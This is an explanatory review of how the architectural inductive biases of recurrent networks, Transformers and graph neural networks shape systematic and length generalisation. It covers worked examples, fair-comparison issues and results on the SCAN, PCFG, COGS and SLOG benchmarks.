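# Inductive biases of Transformers, recurrent networks and graph neural networks on tests of systematic generalisation

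## How the three architectures work and how their generalisation is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. The architecture, which training does not change, determines which parts of the input enter each calculation and which calculations share weights.

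Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier items. Transformers, the basis of today's large language models, let every item in a sequence draw on every other item in a single step. Graph neural networks (GNNs) take a graph as input, which is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and pass information along the edges.

Networks of all three kinds can fit the same training examples but give different outputs on inputs unlike those examples. To find out why, researchers often use small artificial tasks, such as summing digits or finding routes through a graph, because they know the exact rule for each task and can choose how the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

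### Several rules for the same data

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. In an example from Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), *What They Do When in Doubt*, a function turns 3 into 6, and the learner must predict what it turns 4 into. The answer is 8 if the function doubles its input, 7 if it adds 3, and 6 if it always returns 6. All three rules fit the one example, so a learner's preference among them must come from something other than the data. Architecture is only one source of inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, also count penalties on large weights, the order of the training examples and the training algorithm itself.

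Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on a single example, in which a string of $l$ copies of the letter a maps to $2l$ copies of b, and then tested them on inputs up to three letters shorter or longer. They repeated this from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and counted the runs whose test answers all matched a given rule. With $l = 20$, an LSTM (the most widely used kind of RNN, here in a plain version without attention) doubled its input in 94 of the 100 runs. With $l = 10$, it instead added ten letters to its input in 95 runs. The Transformer memorised the training output and repeated it in every run at every $l$ from 5 to 20, regardless of the input. The LSTM's switch from doubling to adding shows that the preferred rule can depend on the length of the training example as well as on the architecture.

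Systematic generalisation means solving new problems by recombining parts and rules learned in training. Csordás (2023) gives two arithmetic examples in *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models*. A network that can work out $(a + b) \times c$ should also manage $(a \times b) + c$, and one that has learned to add lists of up to five numbers should be able to add six. The second example is a case of length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer or larger than any seen in training. Test inputs are in-distribution if they are drawn in the same way as the training inputs, and out-of-distribution if they differ in a controlled way, such as lists of six to twenty numbers after training on lists of up to five.

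Training does not directly push a network to generalise in this sense. As Csordás explains, the training set contains no information about what the network should do outside its range, so a network that has memorised every example scores as well as one that has found the rule. Knowing that an architecture could represent the rule does not help much either, because expressivity only means that some setting of the weights solves the task, while learnability depends on whether training finds that setting. For example, most RNNs can simulate a computer with bounded memory if given the right weights, but in practice they often fail to learn algorithms.

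### Recurrent networks

A simple RNN keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and updates it at each item $x_t$ of the sequence:

$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear and fixed, usually the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every value to between −1 and 1.

Suppose a recurrent network has to add up the list 2, 1, 4, 3. Let its state be a single number, with $W = U = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\sigma$ the rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As the network reads the list, its state becomes 2, 3, 7 and then 10. If a fifth item, 5, arrives, the same step gives 15. The same weights also work for a list of fifty items.

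The architecture makes this kind of solution easy to learn because it allows few others. The network applies the same update rule at every position, and the state $h$ has to carry everything it will need from the past. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compare this with the induction step of a mathematical proof. The next item depends on the past only through the state: $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$.

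They also measured whether networks profit from it. For a given task they looked for the smallest training set with which a network learns it, once for each sequence length $n$ separately ($N_n^*$) and once for all lengths up to $L$ together ($N_{joint}^*$). The ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{joint}^*}$$

exceeds 1 if examples of one length help the network with other lengths. The task was addition modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. For LSTMs $\kappa$ lay far above 1, except when the network had to read the whole input before writing out its running totals. For Transformers it stayed near 1 or below it with every kind of training target. A value below 1 means that one Transformer for all lengths needed more data than separate Transformers for each length put together.

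The LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the memory cell $c$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. They control, respectively, how much of the old cell to keep, how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and how much to pass on. No squeezing function acts on the cell between steps, so it can grow. With $f_t = i_t = 1$ and a candidate close to 1 at each item, the cell takes values of roughly 1, 2, 3, 4 on the example list, so it counts the items.

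In a simple RNN with the hyperbolic tangent, state values stay between −1 and 1. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that with limited numerical precision, the LSTM can count without bound, while the simple RNN and the GRU, a lighter gated relative of the LSTM, can distinguish only a fixed number of situations. An RNN with the rectifier can also count, which is why the running sum above works. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that LSTMs also cope better with vanishing gradients, the fading of the training signal over many steps.

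### Self-attention

A Transformer layer starts from one vector $h_i$ for each item, or token. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The match between item $i$'s query and item $j$'s key decides how much item $j$ contributes to the new vector for item $i$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

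where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction, known as the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so self-attention takes a weighted average. A Transformer runs several such averages, the attention heads, side by side. It then adds the result to the old vector and sends each item separately through a small feed-forward network.

For the list 2, 1, 4, 3, each item is again a single number and all three matrices equal 1. The item with value 1 has scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.24, which give an average of 3.49, close to the largest number in the list. The item with value 2 has scores of 4, 2, 8 and 6 and an average of 3.84. The layer computes all four results at the same time.

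If we shuffle the list, the item with value 1 still ends up at 3.49, because the formula doesn't use positions. Reordering the inputs of a self-attention layer reorders its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. This property, called permutation equivariance, greatly reduces what the network has to learn when order is irrelevant to the task. A four-item list has 24 orderings, and a network without this property might have to learn each one separately.

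Nothing comparable helps with length. If the queries are all zero, every weight is 1/4, the average is 2.5, and a feed-forward network that multiplies by 4 gives the correct sum, 10. Adding a fifth item, 5, raises the average to 3, which the same network turns into 12 instead of 15. On lists of four, "add the numbers" and "take the mean times four" fit the same data. Csordás describes this as a choice between a four-way adder, which finishes in one step but works only for four numbers, and a two-way adder that the network applies repeatedly. He adds that networks without a flexible number of steps tend towards the four-way adder, since it always fits into a single step.

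Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025) prove in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* that softmax attention can tell different collections of items apart even though it computes an average, provided that at least two of the input vectors differ. Adding one marker token guarantees this. The result concerns expressivity, so it does not show that training will find such weights from short lists.

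### Message passing and graph convolution

GNNs put the structure into the input. Each node $v$ has a state $h_v$, and each edge may have a label or feature $e_{vw}$. In the general form of Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, one layer computes

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. After the last layer, a readout function can combine all node states into one answer for the graph. The sum is one possible aggregation, that is, one way to merge the messages that reach a node. A mean, maximum or minimum works too, since none of these depends on the order of the neighbours.

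In the example, the four numbers form a chain, 2–1–4–3. Each message is the neighbour's value, and the update adds the sum of the messages to the node's own value. One layer gives 3, 7, 8 and 7. Message passing is local by design, so the first node's result depends only on itself and its single neighbour. The 3 at the far end is three edges away and needs three layers to affect the first node.

If the network aggregates with the maximum instead of the sum, and each node keeps the larger of its old value and the aggregated one, the states become 2, 4, 4, 4 after one layer and 4, 4, 4, 4 after two. The same rule finds the largest number in a chain of ten nodes, but if that number is at one end, it takes nine layers to reach the other. So the rule works on larger graphs as long as the number of layers grows with them.

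Thomas Kipf and Max Welling's widely used form of graph convolution is a special case. Gilmer and colleagues write its message as $c_{vw} h_w$ with $c_{vw} = 1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\deg(w)}$, where the degree $\deg(v)$ is the number of edges at node $v$, and its update as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W m_v)$. With $W = 1$ the chain gives 0.71, 3.41, 2.62 and 2.83. The formula ignores a node's own value unless the node has an edge to itself, which users normally add. Training adjusts only $W$. The shape of the graph determines the mixing proportions, whereas in self-attention they depend on the content of the items.

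### Self-attention as message passing on a complete graph

Transformers and graph neural networks (GNNs) are closely related. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) starts from graph attention networks, which are GNNs that weight each neighbour's message by a softmax over query–key scores. Their update uses the self-attention formula, except that it sums over a node's neighbours instead of over all items. If every node is connected to every other node and to itself, the two updates are the same.

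The softmax needs some care, because each weight depends on all the scores at once, while a message should depend only on its sender and receiver. Battaglia and colleagues solve this by letting the message carry two parts, the unnormalised weight $a_{ij} = \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$ and the value $v_j$. The aggregation step then computes

$$\frac{\sum_j a_{ij} v_j}{\sum_j a_{ij}}$$

which is the self-attention average. The rest of the Transformer layer, the addition of the old vector and the feed-forward network, serves as the update function $U$. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the equivalence as a theorem: a standard Transformer encoder layer is one step of message passing on the complete graph.

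Attention can also be made local to a graph. Stoll and colleagues add a table of numbers $B$ to the attention scores before the softmax, where $B_{ij}$ can be set to zero for pairs that share an edge and minus infinity for all others. On the chain, if each item can also attend to itself, the item with value 2 draws only on 2 and 1, and its result falls from 3.84 to 1.88. Another choice of $B$ blocks later positions, which gives the causal attention of language models. Because that mask depends on the order of the items, causal attention is sensitive to order even without other information about position.

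The equivalence explains a GNN's head start on graph problems. The GNN's input specifies which of the $n^2$ pairs of items matter, while a Transformer has to learn this from data.

### Positions and repeated layers

Without information about the order of its inputs, a Transformer could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Positional encodings supply that information. An absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the vector of the item there, while a relative encoding changes the attention score of each pair of items according to the distance between them. Joshi describes both kinds as giving the network hints about order without making it compute sequentially. Encodings differ greatly in how they behave at positions beyond the training range.

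An ordinary Transformer passes its items through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) instead applies one block repeatedly, $H^{t+1} = F_\theta(H^t)$, where $H^t$ holds the vectors of all items after $t$ rounds and every round uses the same weights $\theta$. This is called recurrence in depth, and it differs from the recurrence of an RNN, which applies its rule from one position to the next, in that each round updates the whole sequence. Because the rounds share weights, their number can change after training, a point that *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also makes.

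*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) gives the main argument for reusing the same weights in every layer. In a task that applies several operations in sequence, a standard Transformer learns the first operation in an early layer and the next in a later one. If the training data contains only some orders, each layer learns only some of the operations, and a new order then requires a layer to apply an operation it never learned. When all layers share the same weights, every operation is available at every step. The drawback is lower capacity, since one block has to hold what a stack of separate layers would divide up.

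### Relational inductive biases

Battaglia and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for comparing architectures. They describe each architecture by its entities, the relations between entities that it takes into account, and the rule it applies to them. The constraints on these choices are the architecture's relational inductive biases. The rule's inputs matter, as does how much the network reuses the rule.

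| Architecture | Entities | What interacts in one step | What the network reuses | Effect of reordering the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, LSTM | Steps of a sequence | The current item and the carried state | One update rule at every position | Can change the result |
| Self-attention without positional encoding or mask | Tokens | All pairs | One set of query, key and value weights for all pairs | Reorders the outputs only |
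| Message passing | Nodes | Nodes joined by an edge | One message rule for all edges, one update rule for all nodes | Reorders the outputs only, if the edges move with the nodes |

Their own proposal, the graph network, updates a vector for each edge, then one for each node, then one for the whole graph. They argue that reusing the same update functions across edges and nodes saves data. For example, a scene with four balls, each joined to the others by springs, contains twelve examples of how one ball acts on another. Reuse also lets one network run on graphs of any size. They cite GNNs that learned to predict physical systems and then handled systems with half or twice as many objects. However, the article advocates an approach as well as reviewing research. A network that can run on a larger graph may also still make wrong predictions about it.

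An inductive bias that does not suit the task can harm performance by constraining the network too strongly. Ordinary message passing cannot tell certain different graphs apart, and recursion and conditional steps are hard to represent as a graph. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reported that a Transformer with repeated layers and attention confined to graph neighbours was perfect up to 1.6 times its training range, but its performance then collapsed, while a looser bias on a Boolean logic task led to a gentler decline. Because the two biases were tested on different tasks, this result only hints at a trade-off.

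### What makes a comparison fair

An experiment that compares an RNN with a Transformer changes many things besides the architecture, most obviously size. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a six-layer Transformer of width 256 with a single-layer LSTM of width 768. Despite the differences in depth and width, each has about 4.7 million weights by the usual formulas, excluding the input and output layers.

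When a network reuses its weights, counting them is not enough for a fair comparison with other models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that running a model's layers $N$ times multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly $N$, so a model with 2.6 billion weights and four loops should be compared with an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion. "Equal compute" can also be measured in more than one way. They matched the two models in their own comparison by measured time per training step, although by a rough count of operations the looped model did 1.42 times as much work.

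Results depend on the learning rate, the number of layers and similar settings, so if a researcher tunes a new design carefully but not the old one, part of the measured difference between them comes from the tuning. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained every network with the same three learning rates and five seeds at every training-set size, over 200,000 runs in all.

A comparison of architectures can overlook a difference in the information their input formats provide. If a GNN receives a graph's edges directly and a Transformer receives them as a string of text, the Transformer has to reconstruct the structure that the GNN is given. Supplying the edges through the attention table $B$ removes most of that difference.

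The format of the training targets can reverse a ranking outright. For the parity task, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, Ebrahimi and colleagues found these minimum numbers of training examples for strings of 2 to 10 symbols:

| Training target | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 549 | 21 |
| All running totals, written after the whole input | 198 | 692 |
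| A running total beside each input symbol | 313 | 4 |

The LSTM does badly in the middle row probably because it has to hold the whole string in its state before it can write the first total. A Transformer can attend to the input and to the totals it has already written. Targets for intermediate states also appear in work on graph algorithms, where researchers call them hints. A comparison in which only one network receives hints is weak evidence about architecture.

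Finally, results depend on which runs are reported. Dehghani and colleagues trained ten networks for a set of question-answering tasks and kept the one that did best on validation data. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a training set as large enough if one of fifteen runs succeeded. Best-run results show whether training can find a solution, while a mean over seeds shows how reliably it does. The two can differ greatly out of distribution, where runs that behave identically on the training data may follow different rules. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment with $l = 10$, the LSTM with attention added in 40 runs out of 100, doubled in 28 and memorised in 18. Reporting only the best seed could therefore have supported any of these three rules, depending on which one was counted as success.

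## Translating commands and sentences: SCAN, PCFG and COGS

In many tests of systematic generalisation, a network must translate one sequence of symbols into another. The network's encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the output one symbol at a time. Researchers generate all the examples from a small grammar and reserve chosen combinations for the test.

### Commands in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced the best-known of these tasks, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Its inputs are simple English commands and its outputs are sequences of actions. For example, "look opposite left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN LOOK LTURN LTURN LOOK, because "opposite left" puts two left turns before the action and "twice" repeats the result. Critics have objected that in such tasks the command itself specifies the steps.

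Researchers split SCAN's 20,910 examples into training and test sets in several ways. In the random split, 80% of the examples are for training and the rest are for testing. In the jump split, the training set contains every command without the word "jump", plus "jump" as a command on its own. The test commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk and jump", use the verb in constructions that appear in training only with other verbs. In the length split, the training outputs have at most 22 actions and the test outputs have more.

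Recurrent networks were almost perfect on the random split and failed on the other two. Lake and Baroni's best network got 1.2% of the jump commands right (Russin, Jo and colleagues, 2019, *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*). A later recurrent network reached 12.5% (Baroni, 2019, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*). Convolutional networks, which compute each new vector from a small window of neighbouring items, did much better, getting about 69% on the jump split (Dessì and Baroni, 2019, *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*). But their errors were unsystematic, and Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019, *Compositionality decomposed*) take this as a sign that the network had not fully mastered any of the rules. An ordinary Transformer with absolute positional encoding scored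 0% on the length split.

Specialised methods have since solved the jump split. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2021) combined an LSTM with a learned dictionary that translates single input words into output symbols. Most versions of this model reached 99% accuracy in at least one seed. GECA, which creates extra training examples by swapping fragments that occur in the same contexts, succeeded in every run.

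### PCFG and COGS

Hupkes and colleagues built PCFG, a dataset of nested operations on lists. For example, the input "reverse copy O14 O4 C12 J14 W3" has the output "W3 J14 C12 O4 O14". The productivity split tests models on longer and deeper expressions than those in training. Outputs have up to 200 symbols in training and up to 736 in the test. The systematicity split tests new combinations of familiar operations.

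Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to natural language. The network receives an English sentence and has to write its meaning as a logical formula. "The cake on the table burned" becomes

`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1,x4) AND burn.theme(x5,x1)`

The star stands for "the", and the numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. The last term means that the cake is the thing that burned.

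The 24,155 training examples of COGS have deliberate gaps, and the test covers 21 ways of filling them, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of the cases are lexical. In one of them, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training and only an object in the test. The other three are structural:

- Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and as subjects in the test.
- Chains of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table") go at most two levels deep in training and three to twelve levels deep in the test.
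- The same limits apply to clauses inside clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced").

Kim and Linzen trained three networks with 9.5 to 11 million weights and five random seeds each. All three were right on 96% to 99% of in-distribution sentences. On the generalisation set the Transformer scored 35%, the LSTM 32% and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, 16%. All three scored at or near zero on the structural cases. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the output ended too early. A Transformer with five times as many weights did no better.

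### Tuning the Transformer

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber objected that these baselines used machine translation settings without adapting them. Four changes raised the Transformer's scores from 50% to 85% on PCFG productivity and from 35% to 81% on COGS.

The first change concerns the size of the input vectors. Absolute positional encoding adds position vectors to word vectors, so their relative sizes matter. The usual method multiplies the word vectors by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is their dimension. The alternative initialises the word vectors differently and divides the position vectors by $\sqrt{d}$. On COGS, accuracy was 78% with the usual method, 62% with no scaling and 80% with the alternative. On PCFG productivity, the corresponding figures were 47%, 63% and 65%, but the runs behind the 47% average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

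The second change was to drop early stopping, the practice of ending training once results on a validation set no longer improve. The COGS validation set is in-distribution, and networks get almost everything in it right early on, so training ended while generalisation was still improving. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber switched early stopping off in Kim and Linzen's own code and changed nothing else, and the score rose from 35% to 65%. The original version was also sensitive to the random seed, scoring 2.5% with seed 2 instead of seed 1. The remaining rise to 81% came from the new scaling, a constant learning rate and the removal of label smoothing, which trains a network not to be fully certain of its outputs.

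On PCFG they trained for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25, and scores rose from 50% to 65% on productivity and from 72% to 87% on systematicity. They attribute these gains to the longer training alone. But equally long runs with the usual scaling averaged only 47% on productivity, so the change in scaling probably contributed too.

The third change, relative positional encoding, addresses the end-of-sequence problem. At each step the decoder outputs either the next symbol or a marker that ends the sequence. If no training output has more than 22 actions, the rule "stop when the command is finished or after 22 actions, whichever comes first" fits the data as well as "stop when the command is finished". With absolute positions, the decoder receives the position number and can easily learn the rule with the 22-action limit. Relative encoding supplies only the distances between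 items, which makes that rule much harder to express.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) had already traced most of the failure on longer SCAN commands to networks not stopping at the right place. They ignored the network's end marker and cut each output off at its correct length. With training outputs of up to 26 actions, this raised the score from 0% to 76%, and to 82% when the network had trained without an end marker.

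At SCAN's original limit of 22 actions, relative encoding raised the score only to 20%, because 80% of the test commands also contain combinations absent from the shorter training commands. A Transformer with both relative encoding and shared layers reached the often-quoted 100% on an easier split, whose limit of 26 actions removes most of this second difficulty.

The fourth change was to use the same weights in every layer. The table gives mean percentage accuracies over five seeds for all four combinations and the earlier baselines.

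| Task | Earlier baseline | Absolute, separate layers | Absolute, shared layers | Relative, separate layers | Relative, shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN length, limit 26 | 0 | 30 | 21 | 72 | 100 |
| PCFG productivity | 50 | 65 | 78 | Unstable training | 85 |
| PCFG systematicity | 72 | 87 | 93 | 89 | 96 |
| COGS | 35 | 80 | 78 | 81 | 77 |

On PCFG, where the network has to apply the same operations repeatedly and in new orders, sharing layers helped with both kinds of positional encoding. Sharing cut the number of weights from 44.7 million to 7.9 million, so a larger model cannot explain the gain. On SCAN, sharing helped only in combination with relative positions. On COGS, neither change to the architecture made much difference, and almost all of the rise from 35% came from the training procedure. None of the four changes moved the score much on the hardest splits of CFQ,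 a task that translates questions into database queries, where the average rose only from 19% to 20%.

All four versions scored 100% on in-distribution SCAN and COGS examples, but their scores on longer SCAN commands ranged from 21% to 100%. In-distribution accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer any of them. Neither benchmark came with a validation set for generalisation, so Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber had to compare settings on the test cases themselves and reported the best scaling for each. This makes their scores somewhat optimistic.

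### The Neural Data Router

The same three researchers then changed the Transformer layer itself in *The Neural Data Router* (2022). Their target was nested computation, in which a network must finish an inner step before it can start the outer one. An ordinary layer updates every item in every round, whether or not its inputs are ready. The Neural Data Router adds a copy gate:

$$h_i' = g_i \odot u_i + (1 - g_i) \odot h_i$$

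$h_i$ is the old vector of item $i$, $u_i$ is the newly computed one, and $g_i$ is a list of values between 0 and 1 that a second small network computes from the result of the attention step. If $g_i$ is close to 0, the item keeps its old vector. The network can thus leave an outer function unchanged for several rounds until the inner result is ready, and keep a finished result until it is needed.

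Geometric attention, the second addition, favours the nearest match. Each pair of items gets a matching score $P_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which can depend on whether item $j$ lies to the left or to the right. The attention weight is

$$A_{ij} = P_{ij} \prod_{k} (1 - P_{ik})$$

where the product runs over all items $k$ that lie closer to $i$ than $j$ does. If two items both match with a score of 0.9 and nothing lies between, the nearer gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther 0.09. A softmax would have given them equal weights. In a long expression with many similar parts, an operation therefore finds its own operand next to it, however many others follow.

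The network also shares weights across its layers. It was perfect on chains of look-up functions longer than any in training, and nearly perfect on simple arithmetic and on more deeply nested list operations. These tasks resemble PCFG more than COGS, and the results are strong evidence that the two mechanisms help when a problem has a clear order of steps. Other researchers have changed what a Transformer stores. The Edge Transformer, for example, keeps a vector for every pair of words.

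### Structural cases and the format of the output

*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) shows that the tuned Transformer's 81% on COGS combines 95% on the lexical cases with 0% on the three structural ones. T5 and BART, two Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, both scored 0% on the subject phrases and the nested clauses. On the nested prepositional phrases, T5 scored 9% and BART 12%.

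Wu and colleagues suspected that the notation in COGS was lowering models' scores. Every variable is written as "x", an underscore and a number, and "x" follows a comma more than ten times as often as the most frequent proper name does. When they removed the "x" and underscore, which carry no meaning, the Transformer's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on one of the hardest lexical cases, proper names that occur alone in training and as objects in the test. Structural scores stayed almost the same, though other changes to the examples improved them.

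Wu and colleagues also found a much larger gap between the architectures than Kim and Linzen had. With long training and 20 seeds, the Transformer scored 81% on COGS and the LSTM 32%, although the LSTM had more than twice as many weights. Kim and Linzen had reported a near-tie, 35% to 32%, because they stopped training the Transformer too soon. Wu and colleagues kept close to the original LSTM configuration, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

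### Models that build trees and graphs

Some semantic parsers, programs that turn sentences into formulas, contain explicit rules for combining parts. In the AM parser, a neural network predicts a small piece of a graph for each word and a tree that connects the words. Fixed operations then join the pieces. "Apply" fills an open slot in one piece with another, as when "boy" becomes the agent of "sleep", and "modify" attaches an addition such as "on the table" to a noun. These operations work the same way at any depth in the sentence. The graph is the parser's output and the rules for building it are not learned, so the parser is not a message-passing graph neural network.

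*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compares the AM parser with earlier models on COGS. With the standard training set, the AM parser averaged 78.3% (with a standard deviation of almost 23 points), about the same as BART's 77.5%. A larger training set, with 100 examples instead of one for each held-out word, raised the AM parser to 98.4% and BART to 82.7%. LeAR, another rule-based model, reached 98.9% with the standard set. BART also did badly on the structural cases when it had to write each sentence's syntax tree instead of its meaning, so the notation of the formulas cannot fully explain its errors on those cases.

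With rule-based models scoring close to 100%, Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) extended the structural part of COGS in *SLOG*. Its 17 structural cases fall into four groups: deeper or shallower nesting, modified nouns in new positions, gaps in new positions ("the cat that Emma gave a cake to"), and new kinds of questions. The 32,755 training examples include relative clauses and simple questions, but not the tested combinations. They also include standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table", which give the network evidence that such phrases are not tied to the object position.

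A Transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, T5 40.6%, the language model LLaMA 40.1% and the AM parser 70.8%. The parser scored 0% on relative clauses with an indirect-object gap and on questions that reach into an embedded clause ("What did Emma say that the cat found?"), because the operations in its built-in algebra cannot express them.

Pretraining can supply part of the missing bias without any rules. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), Lindemann and colleagues trained T5 on transformations of syntax trees before training it on the task. Two versions of the method scored 8 and 14 points higher than ordinary T5 on clauses embedded in the middle of others five or more levels deep.

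Wei (2026), *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, replaces the fixed operations with a learned update that each word applies to itself and its immediate neighbours, up to 60 times with the same weights. The update runs on the output of BERT, a pretrained Transformer, after that output is compressed into a set of 32 codes. The system scored 67.3%, with at least 99% on 11 of the 17 cases and 0% on four others. Its failures came from modifiers attached to the subject and questions about an object. However, its training targets were grammatical categories from a hand-designed grammar, a form of intermediate supervision that the plain Transformer did not receive.

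Wei's second paper (2026), *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, returns to fixed rules but uses categories that record direction. The label S\NP marks a phrase that needs a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence, and S/NP marks one that needs it on the right. With the same BERT encoder as the AM parser, the system scored 75.9% to the parser's 70.8%, but this difference is within the variation between random seeds. It scored higher than the parser on all five cases where a phrase or gap moves to a new position, by 30 points on average, and lower on all six cases of nesting, by 32. A larger pretrained encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, raised its score to 90.7%, the best result on SLOG. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of the cases.

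| SLOG case | Transformer from scratch | AM parser | Wei, learned local rules | Wei, directed rules with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 13.1 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Embedded clauses at the end of the sentence, depth 5–12 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 64.8 |
| Embedded clauses in the middle, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 |
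| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on the subject | 0.0 | 55.8 | 4.7 | 52.0 |
| Relative clause with gap in the indirect object | 4.7 | 0.0 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Question into an embedded clause | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.7 |
| All 17 cases | 27.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 90.7 |

In the first two rows, the plain Transformer handles depth 3 but fails beyond depth 4. Training includes depths 0 to 2 and depth 4, so depth 3 is new but within the training range. The Transformer can evidently form a nesting that was absent from training, but here it cannot extrapolate to longer and deeper sentences.

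Four of the directed grammar's 26 categories exist only because SLOG added relative clauses and questions. A designer who knows the test can therefore prepare the grammar for it, which the designer of a plain Transformer cannot do. The 90.7% result shows how well rules work when they fit the language, but it also depends on a pretrained encoder.

### Changing the training data instead

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, which kept the standard Transformer architecture and changed the training. They trained the network on 100,000 small puzzles, each of which gives invented words new meanings, shows a few examples and asks for the meaning of a new phrase. If "dax" stands for a red circle and "fep" for "three times", then "dax fep" is three red circles. The words mean something else in the next puzzle,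 so the network can't rely on memorising them and has to learn to work out meanings from examples and combine them. On such puzzles, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the Transformer about 82%.

The method also worked on parts of the older tasks. Its error rate was at most 0.22% on SCAN's jump split and two similar ones, and 0.87% on the 18 lexical cases of COGS. The same Transformer with ordinary training made at least seven times as many errors. But on SCAN's length split and the three structural cases of COGS, the network got everything wrong. An earlier meta-learning method for COGS, from Conklin and colleagues in 2021, also had 88% accuracy on the lexical cases and 0% on the structural ones. Training on many tasks can therefore make a Transformer systematic in how it handles words, yet leave it unable to handle structures that its training puzzles never contained.

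Large pretrained language models can now solve SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 fourteen worked examples that break long commands into shorter ones, and the model reached at least 99% accuracy on every split, including the length split. SCAN remains useful for comparing small networks trained from scratch, which cannot have learned the meaning of "twice" elsewhere.

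*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that, for small networks, data can replace built-in structure. The COGS training set contains about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a simple noun, a proper name and a noun with a prepositional phrase. A network therefore has many chances to learn that nouns are interchangeable but almost none to learn that noun phrases are. If this asymmetry causes the failure on modified subjects, adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data should fix it, even though the tested kind still never appears as a subject.

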